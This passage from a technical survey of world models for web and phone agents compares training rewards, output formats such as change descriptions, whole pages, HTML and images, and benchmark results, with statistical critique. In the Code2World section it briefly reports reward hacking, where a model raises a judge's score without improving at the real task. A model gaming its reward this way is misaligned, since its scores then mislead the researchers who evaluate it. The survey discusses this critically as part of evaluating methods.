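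| Qwen3-8B trained on the same data to write accessibility trees | 47.77 |

The matched model used 30,920 examples and 390 processor-hours. WebDreamer-7B used more than three million steps, and WebWorld-8B used 1,568 processor-hours. The matched model's lead varies by site. It scores 82.50 percent on the code-hosting site, compared with 54.00 percent for WebWorld-8B, but falls slightly behind on the shop, with 77.78 percent to WebWorld-8B's 79.01.

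The last row of the table is the cleanest comparison, because only the training objective differs. It is also the strangest result. Supervised training on accessibility trees left the model 15 points below its score before training and no better than chance, even though a correct tree should be very easy to match with the true page.

Output length may partly explain this result. WebWorld-8B's predicted trees in this test average 413 tokens, about a tenth of what Chae and colleagues measured for real trees from the same benchmark. If the tree-writing models stop early, their output may end before it reaches the part that changed. The result would then be evidence against long outputs more than against supervised training.

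An obvious objection is that the matched model trained for the very task on which it is then tested, with the same judge, while its competitors did not. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* answers part of it by repeating the test with two judges that played no role in training:

| World model | Qwen3-32B (%) | GPT-4o (%) | Llama-3.1-70B (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Predicted-state matching | 80.80 | 81.26 | 79.31 |
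| WebDreamer-7B | 74.51 | 76.91 | 76.10 |
| WebWorld-8B | 70.17 | 74.06 | 76.00 |

With Llama as the judge instead of the training judge, Qwen3-32B, the matched model still leads, but by less. Its lead over WebDreamer-7B shrinks from 6.3 points to 3.2, and its lead over WebWorld-8B from 10.6 to 3.3. So part of the advantage was specific to Qwen3-32B. The check doesn't include the tree-writing model, so that model's score comes from only one judge.

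The task is the same even with a different judge, and the test examples come from the same five sites as the training examples. A task with a different format would provide better evidence. The matched model's descriptions do help other models rank candidate actions, which suggests that the matched model learned more than how to pass a matching test.

### Rewards from a rendered screen

When the prediction is code, the reward can depend on how the code renders in a browser. *Code2World* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) first trains a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with the ordinary token loss to write the next phone screen as HTML. This teaches the model to write valid code, but the loss doesn't measure how the screen looks. Very different HTML can produce the same screen, and one wrong character can ruin a layout.

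In the second stage, a browser renders each HTML page that the model writes, and a vision-language judge gives the resulting image two scores. For the first, the judge compares the image's layout and elements with those of the true next screenshot. For the second, it receives the current screenshot, the action and the rendered image, and scores whether the image is a valid consequence of the action. The reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, and GRPO updates the model to increase it.

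Zheng and colleagues tested each reward separately. Action adherence is a judge's grade for whether the new screen follows from the action, and element alignment is a grade for whether the main elements are where they should be:

| Training | Action adherence | Element alignment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Supervised only | 78.45 | 58.65 |
| With the screenshot reward | 78.90 | 65.40 |
| With the action reward | 88.20 | 60.10 |
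| With both | 94.28 | 71.35 |

The screenshot reward alone improves how the predicted screen looks but not its logic. Zheng and colleagues interpret this as a degree of reward hacking, where the model raises its score without getting better at the real task. A simpler explanation is that changing one counter hardly affects how similar two screenshots look.

The action reward works, but the objection to predicted-state matching applies here too, since a judge scores action adherence on almost the same question used for the reward, without seeing the true next screen. If the mug is out of stock, a predicted confirmation message is still a plausible result of the click and could receive a full score, and only the screenshot reward would reflect the mistake.

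### Similarity, behaviour and a coin flip

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses another reward. A ready-made model turns the predicted and true next states into vectors, and the reward is higher when the two vectors are closer. Different wordings of the same content can then score equally well, and the method needs no judge model, which a world model might learn to exploit. The method improved performance on a text-based household game and on simulated customer service. Those tests do not show a problem that the reward would have on web pages. A page with "2 items" and the same page with "3 items" probably have almost identical vectors, so a model that copied the current page might receive a high reward.

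BehR, a method described in the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), scores a prediction by its effect on an agent. A fixed policy reads the predicted page and then the true page, and each time gives a probability to the action that was recorded next. The reward is

R = −|log π(aₜ₊₁ | ôₜ₊₁) − log π(aₜ₊₁ | oₜ₊₁)|,

where ôₜ₊₁ is the predicted page. If the next recorded action is a click on "Cart", a prediction with the wrong price loses nothing as long as the policy is equally likely to click "Cart". According to the survey, this keeps exact-match accuracy for single steps about the same and substantially improves consistency over whole tasks.

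With any of these rewards, a model might improve simply because of the additional training, for instance by practicing well-formed answers. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) controls for this on VisualWebArena and two text environments. One copy of a model is rewarded when its prediction resembles the true next observation, another when its prediction resembles a mismatched observation, and a third according to a coin flip. If the third copy improved as much as the first, knowledge of the environment could not explain the improvement. The experiments with matching and rendered screens have no such control.

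### Training the world model alongside the agent

All the methods so far train on a fixed set of recordings. Fang and colleagues let the recordings change as the agent improves. Both their agent and their world model start from Llama-3.3-70B, and both learn by the ordinary supervised loss:

1. The agent attempts 1,516 tasks on real websites. The original Llama model judges which attempts succeeded, and only those stay in the data.
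2. The agent trains on the actions in these attempts. The world model trains on the same attempts, rearranged so that the next page is the target.
3. The improved agent attempts the tasks again. Its new successes join the data, and both models go through a second round of training.
4. The second world model then stands in for the web. An agent from the first round works through tasks that had failed before, for up to seven predicted pages each. The attempts judged successful join the real ones to train the final agent.

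An agent that gets further into a website collects pages that the world model has not seen, so each can benefit from the other's progress. GPT-4o graded the predicted pages on a scale from 0 to 100. The overall grade rose from 38.8 for the original Llama model to 43.2 after the first round and 51.8 after the second. The second round mostly improved the first predicted page, whose grade rose from 50.5 to 72.9. The grade for the third consecutive predicted page fell slightly, from 46.3 to 45.3.

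The world model learns from the agent for two rounds, then the agent learns from the world model once and the process stops, so the learning is less mutual than the word "coevolving" in the paper's title suggests. The world model also gets few examples of failed attempts, because only successes stay in the data. Filtering leaves the same gap in other datasets.

*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trains a single model both to choose actions and to predict what the agent observes next. While the agent learns from rewards for completing tasks, an additional loss trains it to predict the observations it receives along the way. This loss has less weight on attempts with a high reward, so its overall weight falls as the agent improves.

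## Should the model write the whole page or only the change?

All these training methods need a decision about what the predicted text should contain. For the click on "Add to cart", a correct prediction could take three forms:

| Output | Prediction for the mug page |
|---|---|
| Whole page | All six lines of the next accessibility tree, or the same page as HTML |
| Summary of the next page | "A product page for a blue mug, with three items in the cart." |
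| Change description | "The cart counter goes from 2 to 3, and a message confirms that the mug is in the cart." |

A change description states only what differs between two successive observations. Chae and colleagues' model writes such descriptions, while WebWorld and WebEvolver write whole pages. Dreamer-7B's output is in between, since it describes the change but leaves out small details.

### The copying problem

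If a click changes 40 tokens in a tree of 4,000, a model that copies the old page gets 99 percent of the tokens right without predicting any of the changes. A second model that gets all 40 changed tokens right but 2 percent of the rest wrong, perhaps in some footer links, is far more useful, yet its accuracy is only 98 percent.

A model that copies the current page is useless for lookahead because it predicts the same page for every candidate action, so the value model has nothing to compare. Copying can happen even after a lot of training. In the "Files" example from *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, the agent is on a to-do list and considers clicking a link to a repository's files. WebWorld's predicted tree begins with the title and address of the to-do list, even though the click should lead to a different page.

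Whole pages also take longer to write. Chae and colleagues compare three candidate actions at each step, so at 4,000 tokens per page, the model would write about 12,000 tokens before each action.

Summarising the next page solves the length problem but may not solve the copying problem. For example, "A product page for a blue mug, with a link to the cart" is a fair summary of the page both before and after the click. Chae and colleagues therefore built their training targets by comparing the two pages, rather than simply summarising the next one.

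### From two pages to a change description

The comparison first has to work out which element of the new page corresponds to which element of the old one. Element numbers are unreliable because they can change on reloading, so Chae and colleagues use each element's name, role and location. Pairing old element i with new element j has the cost

C(i, j) = ωₙ · [names differ] + ωᵣ · [roles differ] + ωₗ · |lᵢ − lⱼ|,

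where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, l is the location and the ωs are weights. For the mug page, let a different name or role cost 1 and each place of distance in the list cost 0.1. These weights are invented. The rows are the old elements and the columns the new ones:

| | Home | Cart | 3 items | Blue mug | Add to cart | Confirmation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
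| link "Home" | 0 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| link "Cart" | 1.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| status "2 items" | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| heading "Blue mug" | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| button "Add to cart" | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0 | 2.1 |

There are 720 ways to give each old element its own partner, and the task is to find the one with the lowest total. Here, picking the lowest number in each row would be enough, but on a page with twenty identical "Add to cart" buttons, that could match several old buttons to the same new one.

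The Hungarian algorithm finds the complete pairing with the lowest total without trying them all. It can subtract a number from a whole row without changing which pairing is lowest, because the total of every complete pairing falls by the same amount. In the table, subtracting 1.0 from the third row gives every row a zero in a different column, and those zeros mark the solution. If the zeros of two rows fall in the same column, the algorithm keeps adjusting rows and columns until each row has a zero in a different column.

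The old counter is paired with the new counter at a cost of 1.0, and the confirmation has no partner. A program can now list the differences:

```
UPDATED   status '2 items'  ->  status '3 items'
ADDED     status 'Blue mug is now in your cart'
DELETED   (nothing)
```

A language model then turns the three lists into prose in two passes. In the first, it condenses them into at most ten key changes. In the second, it receives those changes together with the user's goal, both pages and the action, and writes a line of reasoning followed by a description that starts with "The expected effect is that". The world model trains on this text. One weakness is that the language model has already seen the next page, so its reasoning may lead to an outcome that nothing on the first page suggests.

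Chae and colleagues' printed pseudocode doesn't quite match this procedure. It adds the weights when names and roles are equal, so pairing identical elements would carry the largest penalty. It also keeps the whole new page if a certain condition holds, and that condition is always true, so it would never produce a list of changes. The code they ran presumably differs on both points.

If the new page is much longer than the old one, the procedure is meant to skip the matching and pass on the whole new page. This makes sense for a click on "Cart", where a list of changes would show nearly everything on the mug page as deleted and nearly everything on the cart page as added. The change description then becomes a summary of the new page. Ding and colleagues report that about 36 percent of their web data consists of such full page transitions, so change descriptions save little on those steps.

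### The test on 200 tasks

Chae and colleagues tested the formats on 200 WebArena tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the policy. There were 50 tasks each from the shop and the code-hosting site and 100 from the map. The versions differ in what the value model received when it scored the candidate actions:

| Input to the value model | Shop | Code hosting | Map | Total solved | Success (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
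| Change descriptions from a trained model | 16 | 7 | 21 | 44 | 22.0 |
| No predicted state | 14 | 3 | 19 | 36 | 18.0 |
| Predictions from an untrained, prompted model | 15 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 17.5 |
| Full trees from a trained model | 11 | 3 | 15 | 29 | 14.5 |

They conclude that predicted states and training the world model raise the success rate, and that full trees lower it. But 200 tasks is a small sample. The standard error of a success rate p is √(p(1 − p)/200), which is 2.9 points for the top row and 2.5 for the bottom row. The standard error of the difference between two rows is about 4 points.

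By this measure, the top row's leads of 4 points over no predicted state and 4.5 points over the untrained model are each about one standard error, so either could easily be due to chance. Its lead of 7.5 points over full trees is 1.95 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

This calculation treats the rows as independent samples, although all four versions attempted the same tasks. A paired test would use only the tasks that one version solved and the other did not. Change descriptions had 15 more successes, so the difference passes the threshold if there are at most 58 such tasks. We would expect about 60 if the two versions succeeded independently of each other, but the real number is probably lower because some tasks are easier than others for any agent.

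The advantage of change descriptions over full trees therefore probably holds. The other two differences would hold only if the tasks solved overlapped almost completely, which is unlikely. The test gives reasonable evidence that full trees were the worse format for this model, but little evidence that change descriptions were better than no world model.

### Was it the format or the amount of data?

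Chae and colleagues' tree-writing model learned from far fewer recordings than WebWorld, which also writes full trees. If models simply need more data to write full trees well, the 2024 result is weak evidence about later models.

Xiao and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Qwen3-8B on Chae and colleagues' WebArena data and giving it the same test as WebWorld. A judge model graded whether each prediction showed the effect of the action. The trained model averaged 11.1 percent, compared with 70.1 percent for the 8-billion-parameter version of WebWorld. Xiao and colleagues attribute the low scores to a mismatch in format, since most of the test asks for whole pages and the model had learned to write prose. In the one part of the test that asks for a description in words, the gap is much smaller, with 28.5 percent for the trained model and 37.6 percent for WebWorld. Qwen3-8B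 without the extra training gets 28.8 percent on that part, so the WebArena data gave it no measurable help in describing changes on the open web.

The results are clearer on predicted-state matching, where WebWorld did far better than the tree-writing model trained on little data, so data and training evidently make a large difference for trees. But WebWorld still scored below Dreamer-7B, which writes short descriptions, and below the model that was free to choose its own format, whose predictions average only 92 tokens.

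WebWorld's format also changes during training. Its prompt asks for the full page without truncation, but the second training stage, which teaches it to reason, shortens its answers by about 49 percent. Xiao and colleagues interpret this as a shift from reconstructing everything to keeping the essential changes. If so, even a model with a million training items does better when it doesn't write out the whole page. Judging by length alone, though, the model could equally be omitting elements an agent needs.

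Xiao and colleagues also had WebWorld write both formats for lookahead on MiniWoB++. The agent succeeded on 64.3 percent of tasks without lookahead, 65.5 percent when it compared three predicted trees, and 65.2 percent when it compared three predictions in prose. Success rates on this benchmark have a standard error of about 2 points, so these results show no sign of a difference. The pages are also tiny, so the tree format's main disadvantage, its length, matters little here. Prose was short enough for the agent to compare five predictions at once, and it then succeeded on 65.9 percent of tasks.

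For phones, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?*, trained models on the same recordings to write either change descriptions or descriptions of the whole next screen. A judge rated accuracy, completeness and relevance from 1 to 5 each, for a maximum of 15:

| Model | Whole screen described | Change described |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 5.97 | 9.25 |
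| Xu and colleagues' 8B model | 8.07 | 12.53 |

Here the data are equal, and predictions of changes still score higher than descriptions of the whole screen. However, a description of the whole screen has more to get right, so the two columns of scores are not directly comparable. Most of the gap exists before training, which widens it from 3.3 points to 4.5.

The 2024 result depended partly on the amount of data, since full trees became usable with much more of it, and partly on format, since short descriptions still do as well or better with less data. To separate the two effects, researchers could train the same model separately in each format on WebWorld's recordings, then compare the two versions on the same agent tasks. Xiao and colleagues' lookahead test comes close, but its pages are too small to settle the question.

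### Predicting the change, then applying it

Ding and colleagues need whole pages, because their policy practises on them, but want to avoid training on thousands of copied tokens. Their system, DynaWeb, splits the prediction in two. In the mug example:

1. The world model receives the old tree and the click, reasons about the effect, and writes that the counter goes from 2 to 3 and a confirmation appears.
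2. The same model then writes out the next tree, making those changes and copying the rest.

Ding and colleagues train only the first step. The loss covers the reasoning and the change description, so copied elements don't affect it. For the second step, they rely on the model's existing ability to follow instructions. Their model, GPT-oss-120b, is much larger than Chae and colleagues' and should be able to edit a list reliably. An untrained copy of it also wrote the change descriptions used for training, working directly from the recorded pages. Ding and colleagues did not compare the pages mechanically, so there is no list of differences to check the descriptions against.

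This removes the copying problem from training, but the model still has to write the whole tree every time. DynaWeb limits each output to 8,192 tokens, including both the description and the tree. For long pages, DynaWeb prompts the model to leave out elements the agent is unlikely to use and keep unchanged ones it might need later, so the model has to guess the agent's future actions.

Ding and colleagues report that the model's predicted descriptions of local changes match the reference descriptions 97 percent of the time. They don't explain how they count a match, which matters because two correct descriptions can use different words. The figure covers only describing the change, so it doesn't show how often the model makes a mistake while applying a correct one. For full page transitions, they had GPT-5 grade the resulting pages, which averaged 3.4 out of 4. About 12 percent of these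 pages were completely wrong, which is roughly 4 percent of all steps.

### What each format leaves out

Descriptions of a change usually omit where things are on the screen. Cao and colleagues criticize text-based models for phones because their descriptions leave out the position of components and how much space they take up. A reader can't tell from "A confirmation appears" whether the message covers the checkout button. These descriptions also omit elements that stay the same, but a reader who still has the old page can fill them in. Chae and colleagues' value model, for example, receives the current page along with the predicted change.

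Summaries lose details that someone could check. "The mug is now in the cart" is true whether the shop added one mug or two. If the user has set a spending limit, the value model needs the new total, which a summary may omit. A full tree must include a number for the cart counter, so a mistake there is easy to find.

How much detail a description includes depends largely on its instructions. Dreamer-7B leaves out small details because its training texts do. When Gu and colleagues use an untrained model as the world model, however, they instruct it to make its prediction "as comprehensive and detailed as possible". *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reproduces their prompt.

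Full trees keep the details but use up the context length, the amount of text a model can process at once. Five predicted pages of 4,000 tokens each take 20,000 tokens, while five descriptions of 92 tokens each take about 460. The few lines that matter are also harder to find among the unchanged ones. Xu and colleagues object to describing a whole screen in prose for the same reason, because it gives every element equal weight.

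### Choosing an action needs less than continuing

For lookahead, a one-sentence prediction for each candidate action can be enough. The predictions can leave out anything that would be the same after every action, and any differences that are irrelevant to the goal.

*MobileWorldBench* (2025), a benchmark for phone world models, expresses this by splitting the prediction into two parts. In the notation used so far, with z for the meaning of the change,

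p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ) = Σ_z p(z | oₜ, aₜ) · p(oₜ₊₁ | z, oₜ).

The first factor predicts what changes, and the second fills in the screen. When the agent chooses an action, its value model takes a text description of z and the user's goal as input, so the agent doesn't need to compute the second factor. The world model can also estimate whether a statement about the next screen will be true, such as "the cart contains three items". For some choices, one such estimate would be enough.

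A rollout also needs the second factor. For a while, the policy could choose actions using the old page and a growing list of changes. But once it opens the cart, the old page no longer helps, and a sentence saying that the cart lists three items doesn't show which buttons are available. The world model also needs the page's contents as input to predict what the next click will do.

Developers who build world models as practice environments have therefore continued to predict the whole observation. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), from the Qwen Team at Alibaba, draws on more than 10 million trajectories from seven kinds of environment, including phones, websites and desktops. For websites and desktops, it still predicts the next accessibility tree.

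## Can the model predict the screen itself?

An agent that reads only screenshots cannot use an accessibility tree. Many phone agents work this way because, as *ViMo* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2025) points out, a website comes with source code, while a phone app usually offers only its screen. Such an agent also acts by position, for example by tapping 540 pixels from the left and 1,800 from the top. To practise on a predicted screen, it needs a picture with the buttons in the right places.

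Lookahead can work without a prediction of the full screen, but a text description may still omit the detail that decides which action to choose. A shop's page can show that a button is unavailable only by turning it grey, or mark a favourite only with a filled heart. A description such as "the mug page with a confirmation message" leaves out both details.

A world model can produce a picture by generating the pixels, or by writing code that a browser turns into pixels.

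### Generating the pixels

Luo and colleagues' ViMo predicts phone screens with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. In training, a program adds noise ε to the true next screen, and the network learns to predict that noise:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_k, c, k, a)‖².

Here z_k is the next screen with noise added at level k, c is the current screen, and a is the action described in words. ViMo builds on Stable Diffusion, which works on a compressed image where each position represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels.

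This explains why small text comes out garbled. A digit in a cart counter may cover only a few positions, and the loss averages over every position, so drawing an 8 instead of a 3 raises it about as much as getting a patch of background slightly wrong. Small errors leave a picture of a mug recognizable but can change a price. Xu and colleagues add that these models learned mostly from natural images.

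ViMo therefore takes the text out of the picture:

1. Text-recognition software finds the text on the current screen, and a program covers each piece with a white box with a black border. GPT-4o picks out fixed text, such as the letters on a keyboard, which stays in the image.
2. The diffusion model receives the covered screen and the action, and generates the next screen, also with boxes instead of text.
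3. A program finds the boxes by their colour and outline and numbers them.
4. GPT-4o receives the generated screen, the original screen and the action, and writes the text for each box. A program then draws it in a fitting size and colour.

For the mug, the diffusion model only has to draw a box beside the cart icon, and the language model writes "3" in it. The weak point is this handover, because the language model can't write the confirmation message if the diffusion model draws no box for it.

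Luo and colleagues trained ViMo on 19 apps and compared it with a diffusion model that draws everything, text included, and with a language model that writes the next screen as HTML. They measured how similar each predicted screen looks to the true one. A language model and 70 volunteers also judged whether the predicted screens follow from the action:

| System | Visual similarity | Follows the action, model's verdict (%) | Follows the action, people's verdict (%) |
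|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ViMo | 0.74 | 75.39 | 91.12 |
| Diffusion for graphics and text | 0.74 | 63.57 | 58.92 |
| Language model writing HTML | 0.70 | 85.77 | 11.32 |

It clearly helps to separate the text, although the similarity score does not reflect this. The last row is harder to interpret, because the model rated the HTML screens best and people rated them worst. Luo and colleagues suggest that people found these screens unrealistic or incoherent. If the screens' appearance influenced how people answered a question about the action, the row shows little about how well code can capture what an action does.

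ViMo also needs the action in words, so GPT-4o translates a tap at certain coordinates into something like "click the plus icon". Koh, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models* that this relies on an outside model to locate the target. ViMo depends heavily on the translation. An agent chose the right action 46.01 percent of the time without ViMo, 50.16 percent when ViMo made predictions from worded actions, and 45.05 percent when it made them from raw commands.

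### Writing the screen as code

Koh and colleagues' gWorld, like Zheng and colleagues' Code2World, starts from Qwen3-VL and turns a screenshot and an action into HTML for the next screen. The text is always legible because the model writes it as text. For the mug page, the output might look like this (an invented example, much shortened):

```
<div style="width:1080px; height:2400px">
  <svg> ...cart icon... </svg> <span>3</span>
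  <div>[IMG: Blue mug]</div>
  <button>Add to cart</button>
  <div>Blue mug is now in your cart</div>
</div>
```

In Code2World, the outer container is the same size as the real screenshot, so coordinates refer to the same positions in both. The model writes a short label in place of each photo and draws icons as SVG, a format that describes shapes by coordinates. The Code2World prompt printed in *GUI-CC* (2026) contains a description of the action and a screenshot with the action marked on it.

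Larger models write the HTML used for training. For Code2World, GPT-5 converted each screenshot to HTML, a browser rendered it, and a program measured how closely the result matched the screenshot. If the match was too poor, GPT-5 received both images and corrected its code. For gWorld, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the HTML for about 260,000 examples, along with reasoning that leads from the action to the new screen. Gemini had already seen the new screen when it wrote the reasoning, a weakness shared by Chae and colleagues' method. Even so, gWorld models trained on this reasoning beat models trained on reasoning written without seeing the new screen.

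Koh and colleagues tested gWorld on six sets of phone transitions, two of which come from sources that supplied no training data. Three judge models decided whether each predicted screen follows from the current screen and the action, and code that would not render counted as a failure. The averages are:

| Model | Output | Follows the action (%) | Fails to render (%) | Visual similarity (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
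| gWorld 32B | Code | 79.6 | 0.6 | 71.4 |
| gWorld 8B | Code | 74.9 | 1.4 | 70.3 |
| GLM-4.6V 106B | Code | 67.4 | 2.5 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained | Code | 29.2 | 40.1 | 51.8 |
| Emu3.5 34B | Image | 25.8 | – | 70.5 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit 20B | Image | 13.4 | – | 65.2 |

Part of gWorld 8B's improvement from training came from learning to write valid code. Even among the screens that rendered, its accuracy rose from about 49 to 76 percent.

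The image generators show the copying problem again. Emu3.5 matches gWorld 8B on similarity but seldom shows the effect of the action. Its similarity score is high on steps where the real screen barely changed and low elsewhere (correlation 0.92), as we would expect from a model that returns its input with small edits. For gWorld, the correlation is about 0.4. However, the table compares code models that were trained on phone transitions with image generators that were not.

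A small study with 12 people supports the top of the judge models' ranking but not the size of the gaps between models. The participants put gWorld 32B first, with an average rank of 1.68 out of four. They ranked gWorld 8B (2.16) and an untrained Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters (2.19) about equally, although the judge models gave Qwen3-VL only 51.5 percent.

Code is poorly suited to reproducing photographs. About 17 percent of the transitions in the four familiar test sets involve photo-like content such as camera views, and gWorld 8B scores 75.3 percent on these and 75.9 percent on the rest. These similar scores don't show that the model can reproduce photos, because the judges checked whether the screen follows from the action. A grey rectangle in place of a photo can pass that check, even though an agent asked to pick the mug with the floral pattern would need the photo.

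### Half a second or 160?

Koh and colleagues report that gWorld takes 0.55 seconds per screen with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.3 seconds with the larger one, and they cite 160 seconds for ViMo. Of that time, Luo and colleagues attribute 8 seconds to the image and 30 to the text on a V100, an older graphics processor. Koh and colleagues subtract these 38 seconds to allow for faster hardware, which leaves 122 seconds for the rest of ViMo's pipeline.

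The 0.55 seconds consist of 0.25 for writing the page, at 20,000 tokens per second on four H200 processors, and 0.3 for drawing it. The writing speed is probably the total for many screens written in parallel. A model with 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each has 16 gigabytes of weights, and ordinary generation reads all of them for every token. Four H200s can read about 19 terabytes per second, so writing a single screen of 5,000 tokens would take at least four seconds. The 0.55-second figure is therefore relevant to generating training data in bulk, but an agent that needs one prediction would wait longer.

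Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, timed both kinds of model with the same agents. With Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent, a decision took 4.7 seconds without a world model, 14.9 with Code2World and 171.7 with a diffusion model (the unit is not stated but is presumably seconds). Generating code is much faster than diffusion, but it still triples the time per decision. The code is also long, averaging about 4,500 tokens per screen for Code2World in one test, roughly fifty times as many as the shortest change descriptions for web pages.

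### The same recordings in four formats

Koh and colleagues' comparison doesn't settle whether training would let image generators catch up. Xu and colleagues ran the main controlled test of this. Besides the two kinds of description already compared, they trained models on the same phone recordings to predict HTML and the screenshots themselves. They filtered 263,071 recorded steps down to 80,221 and used one of the five source datasets only for testing.

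The judge scored descriptions of changes higher than descriptions of the whole screen on every criterion: 4.26 to 2.66 out of 5 for accuracy, 3.65 to 2.76 for completeness and 4.62 to 2.64 for relevance. The model that describes the whole screen scored slightly lower in total than GPT-5.2, which had no special training.

Xu and colleagues scored the two picture formats on Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, which uses six measures. Action adherence and element alignment have come up before. Action identifiability is whether a judge can work out the action by comparing the current screen with the predicted one, and layout integrity is whether the arrangement of the screen survives. SigLIP and DINOv2 are vision models that turn the predicted and true screens into vectors and compare them. The last column shows an image generator from Google without training on these recordings:

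| Measure | Code, trained | Diffusion, trained | Gemini 3 Pro Image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Action adherence | 96.51 | 79.15 | 92.63 |
| Action identifiability | 94.60 | 80.95 | 83.67 |
| Element alignment | 79.14 | 32.17 | 68.47 |
| Layout integrity | 81.43 | 34.13 | 63.67 |
| SigLIP similarity | 87.11 | 82.19 | 84.89 |
| DINOv2 similarity | 73.87 | 66.94 | 64.11 |
| Average | 85.44 | 62.58 | 76.24 |

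Generating code scores higher than diffusion on every measure. It leads by over 45 points on elements and layout but by only 5 to 7 on overall similarity, which is consistent with the diffusion model drawing plausible screens with unreadable text.

However, the comparison is not perfectly controlled. The text and code models start from Qwen3, while the diffusion models start from two image generators. One filter also favours code. HTML cannot reproduce photographs and some other content, so the filter removes steps whose HTML version does not look enough like the real screenshot. If the diffusion model trained on the same filtered set, as Xu and colleagues describe, its training data left out many of the screens it might have predicted best. Gemini 3 Pro Image, with no training on the recordings, outscores the trained diffusion model on every measure except DINOv2 similarity. The low scores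 on elements and layout therefore reflect the particular diffusion model more than image generation in general.

These scores also can't be used to rank text against pictures, because the two pairs of formats were evaluated on different tests. Only the tests with agents compared all four formats on the same measure, and code's advantage in those tests did not extend to unfamiliar apps.

### Starting from a stored page

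A model that writes every screen from scratch may lay out the same settings page differently each time the agent returns to it, or produce a screen that the app could never show. In *AppDeltaWorld*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) address both problems by looking up a similar page before writing the next screen. For each app, they store recorded screens as HTML, group similar ones into clusters, and note which clusters each action led to.

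Suppose the agent taps the cart icon on the mug page. The system finds the cluster that the current screen belongs to, perhaps "product page". It then divides the screen into a grid of 6 by 12 cells and looks up where recorded taps in the same cell of a product page led. Here, they led to cart pages. A model describes the expected screen in words, and the system uses the description to choose a stored cart page as a template. A second model receives the current screenshot, the action, the description and the template, and writes the new page's code by updating the template. Finally, an image generator creates the photos from captions in the code, and a browser renders the page.

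If no recorded tap matches, the system marks the action as invalid or uncertain instead of inventing a result. This is useful when an agent taps on empty space, but the system would also reject a working button that nobody pressed. The grid is also coarse enough that the plus and minus buttons next to a quantity could share a cell, which measures 180 by 200 pixels on a 1080 by 2400 screen. The second model still receives the exact position, which may correct the mistake.

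Xu, Feng and colleagues tested the system on 500 steps from Chinese phone apps, using the same six measures:

| System | Action adherence | Element alignment | Layout integrity | Average of six |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AppDeltaWorld | 79.69 | 56.26 | 57.43 | 73.51 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 91.73 | 44.00 | 41.70 | 72.34 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, writing HTML | 90.85 | 36.93 | 36.13 | 64.58 |
| Code2World | 63.23 | 37.02 | 36.59 | 56.64 |
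| ViMo | 42.44 | 14.18 | 13.22 | 43.44 |

AppDeltaWorld's narrow lead is weak evidence for the method. About 95 percent of its training steps come from the same collection as the test. GPT-Image-2, an image generator from OpenAI, had no such training and was much better at showing what the action does. Xu, Feng and colleagues also examined the screens and found that GPT-Image-2 places elements more accurately than their own system, contrary to the judge's scores.

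Removing the stored pages from the system lowers action adherence from 79.69 to 65.16. Removing only the image generator raises action adherence slightly, to 81.70, but lowers element alignment by about 6 points. The system uses about 8,300 tokens per screen.

Code2World's result shows how much a specialised model can depend on familiar apps. It scored 94.28 for action adherence on its own benchmark but 63.23 here. Gemini 3 Flash, a general model, scored 92.65 on Code2World's benchmark and 90.85 here.

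GPT-Image-2's result also makes the earlier case against image generation outdated, because that case rested on older or smaller generators. Two systems from October 2026 return to generating images. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) plans the changes to an interface, has a pretrained image generator draw them, and uses checks to remove defective transitions. *Imagine to Act* (2026) edits the current screenshot. It argues that a browser needs every element specified in full, down to margins and colour codes, while an editing model can leave the rest of the screen unchanged.

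### Listing boxes or editing the old screenshot

Cao and colleagues' MobileDreamer keeps the positions and drops the picture. For the mug, part of its list of elements, which they call a "textual sketch", might read:

```
label=text;  text="3";            bbox=[930,80,970,130]
label=text;  text="Add to cart";  bbox=[90,1750,990,1890]
```

Text-recognition software produces the training sketches, so a larger model doesn't have to write HTML. After training on 110,100 steps of recordings, the model found 71 percent of the true elements, and 82 percent of the elements it listed were correct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't trained for the task, found 10 percent of the true elements.

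The matching rule is lenient, though. An element counts as found if its box overlaps enough with the true one or if its text is similar enough. A counter that still reads "2" when it should have changed would pass if it were in the right place. A model could therefore do well by copying the old screen, as it could with token accuracy. Sketches also lose colour, so they can't show that a button has turned grey. Cao and colleagues also expect problems on screens made up mostly of icons.

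Guan and colleagues' Computer-Using World Model generates an image of the next screen in two steps. One model takes a screenshot of Word, Excel or PowerPoint and describes in text what will change, for instance that a dialog for protecting the workbook opens. Qwen-Image-Edit then edits the old screenshot to match. Most clicks in these programs change a small region, and the editor can in principle leave the rest of the screenshot unchanged.

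To see what each part contributes, Guan and colleagues measured the structural similarity between the predicted and true screenshots (1 means identical) and how well the text in the picture survives:

| Description of the change | Image editor | Structural similarity | Text score |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None, action only | Untrained | 0.49 | 0.307 |
| From an untrained model | Untrained | 0.53 | 0.597 |
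| From a trained model | Untrained | 0.54 | 0.574 |
| From a trained model | Trained | 0.67 | 0.716 |

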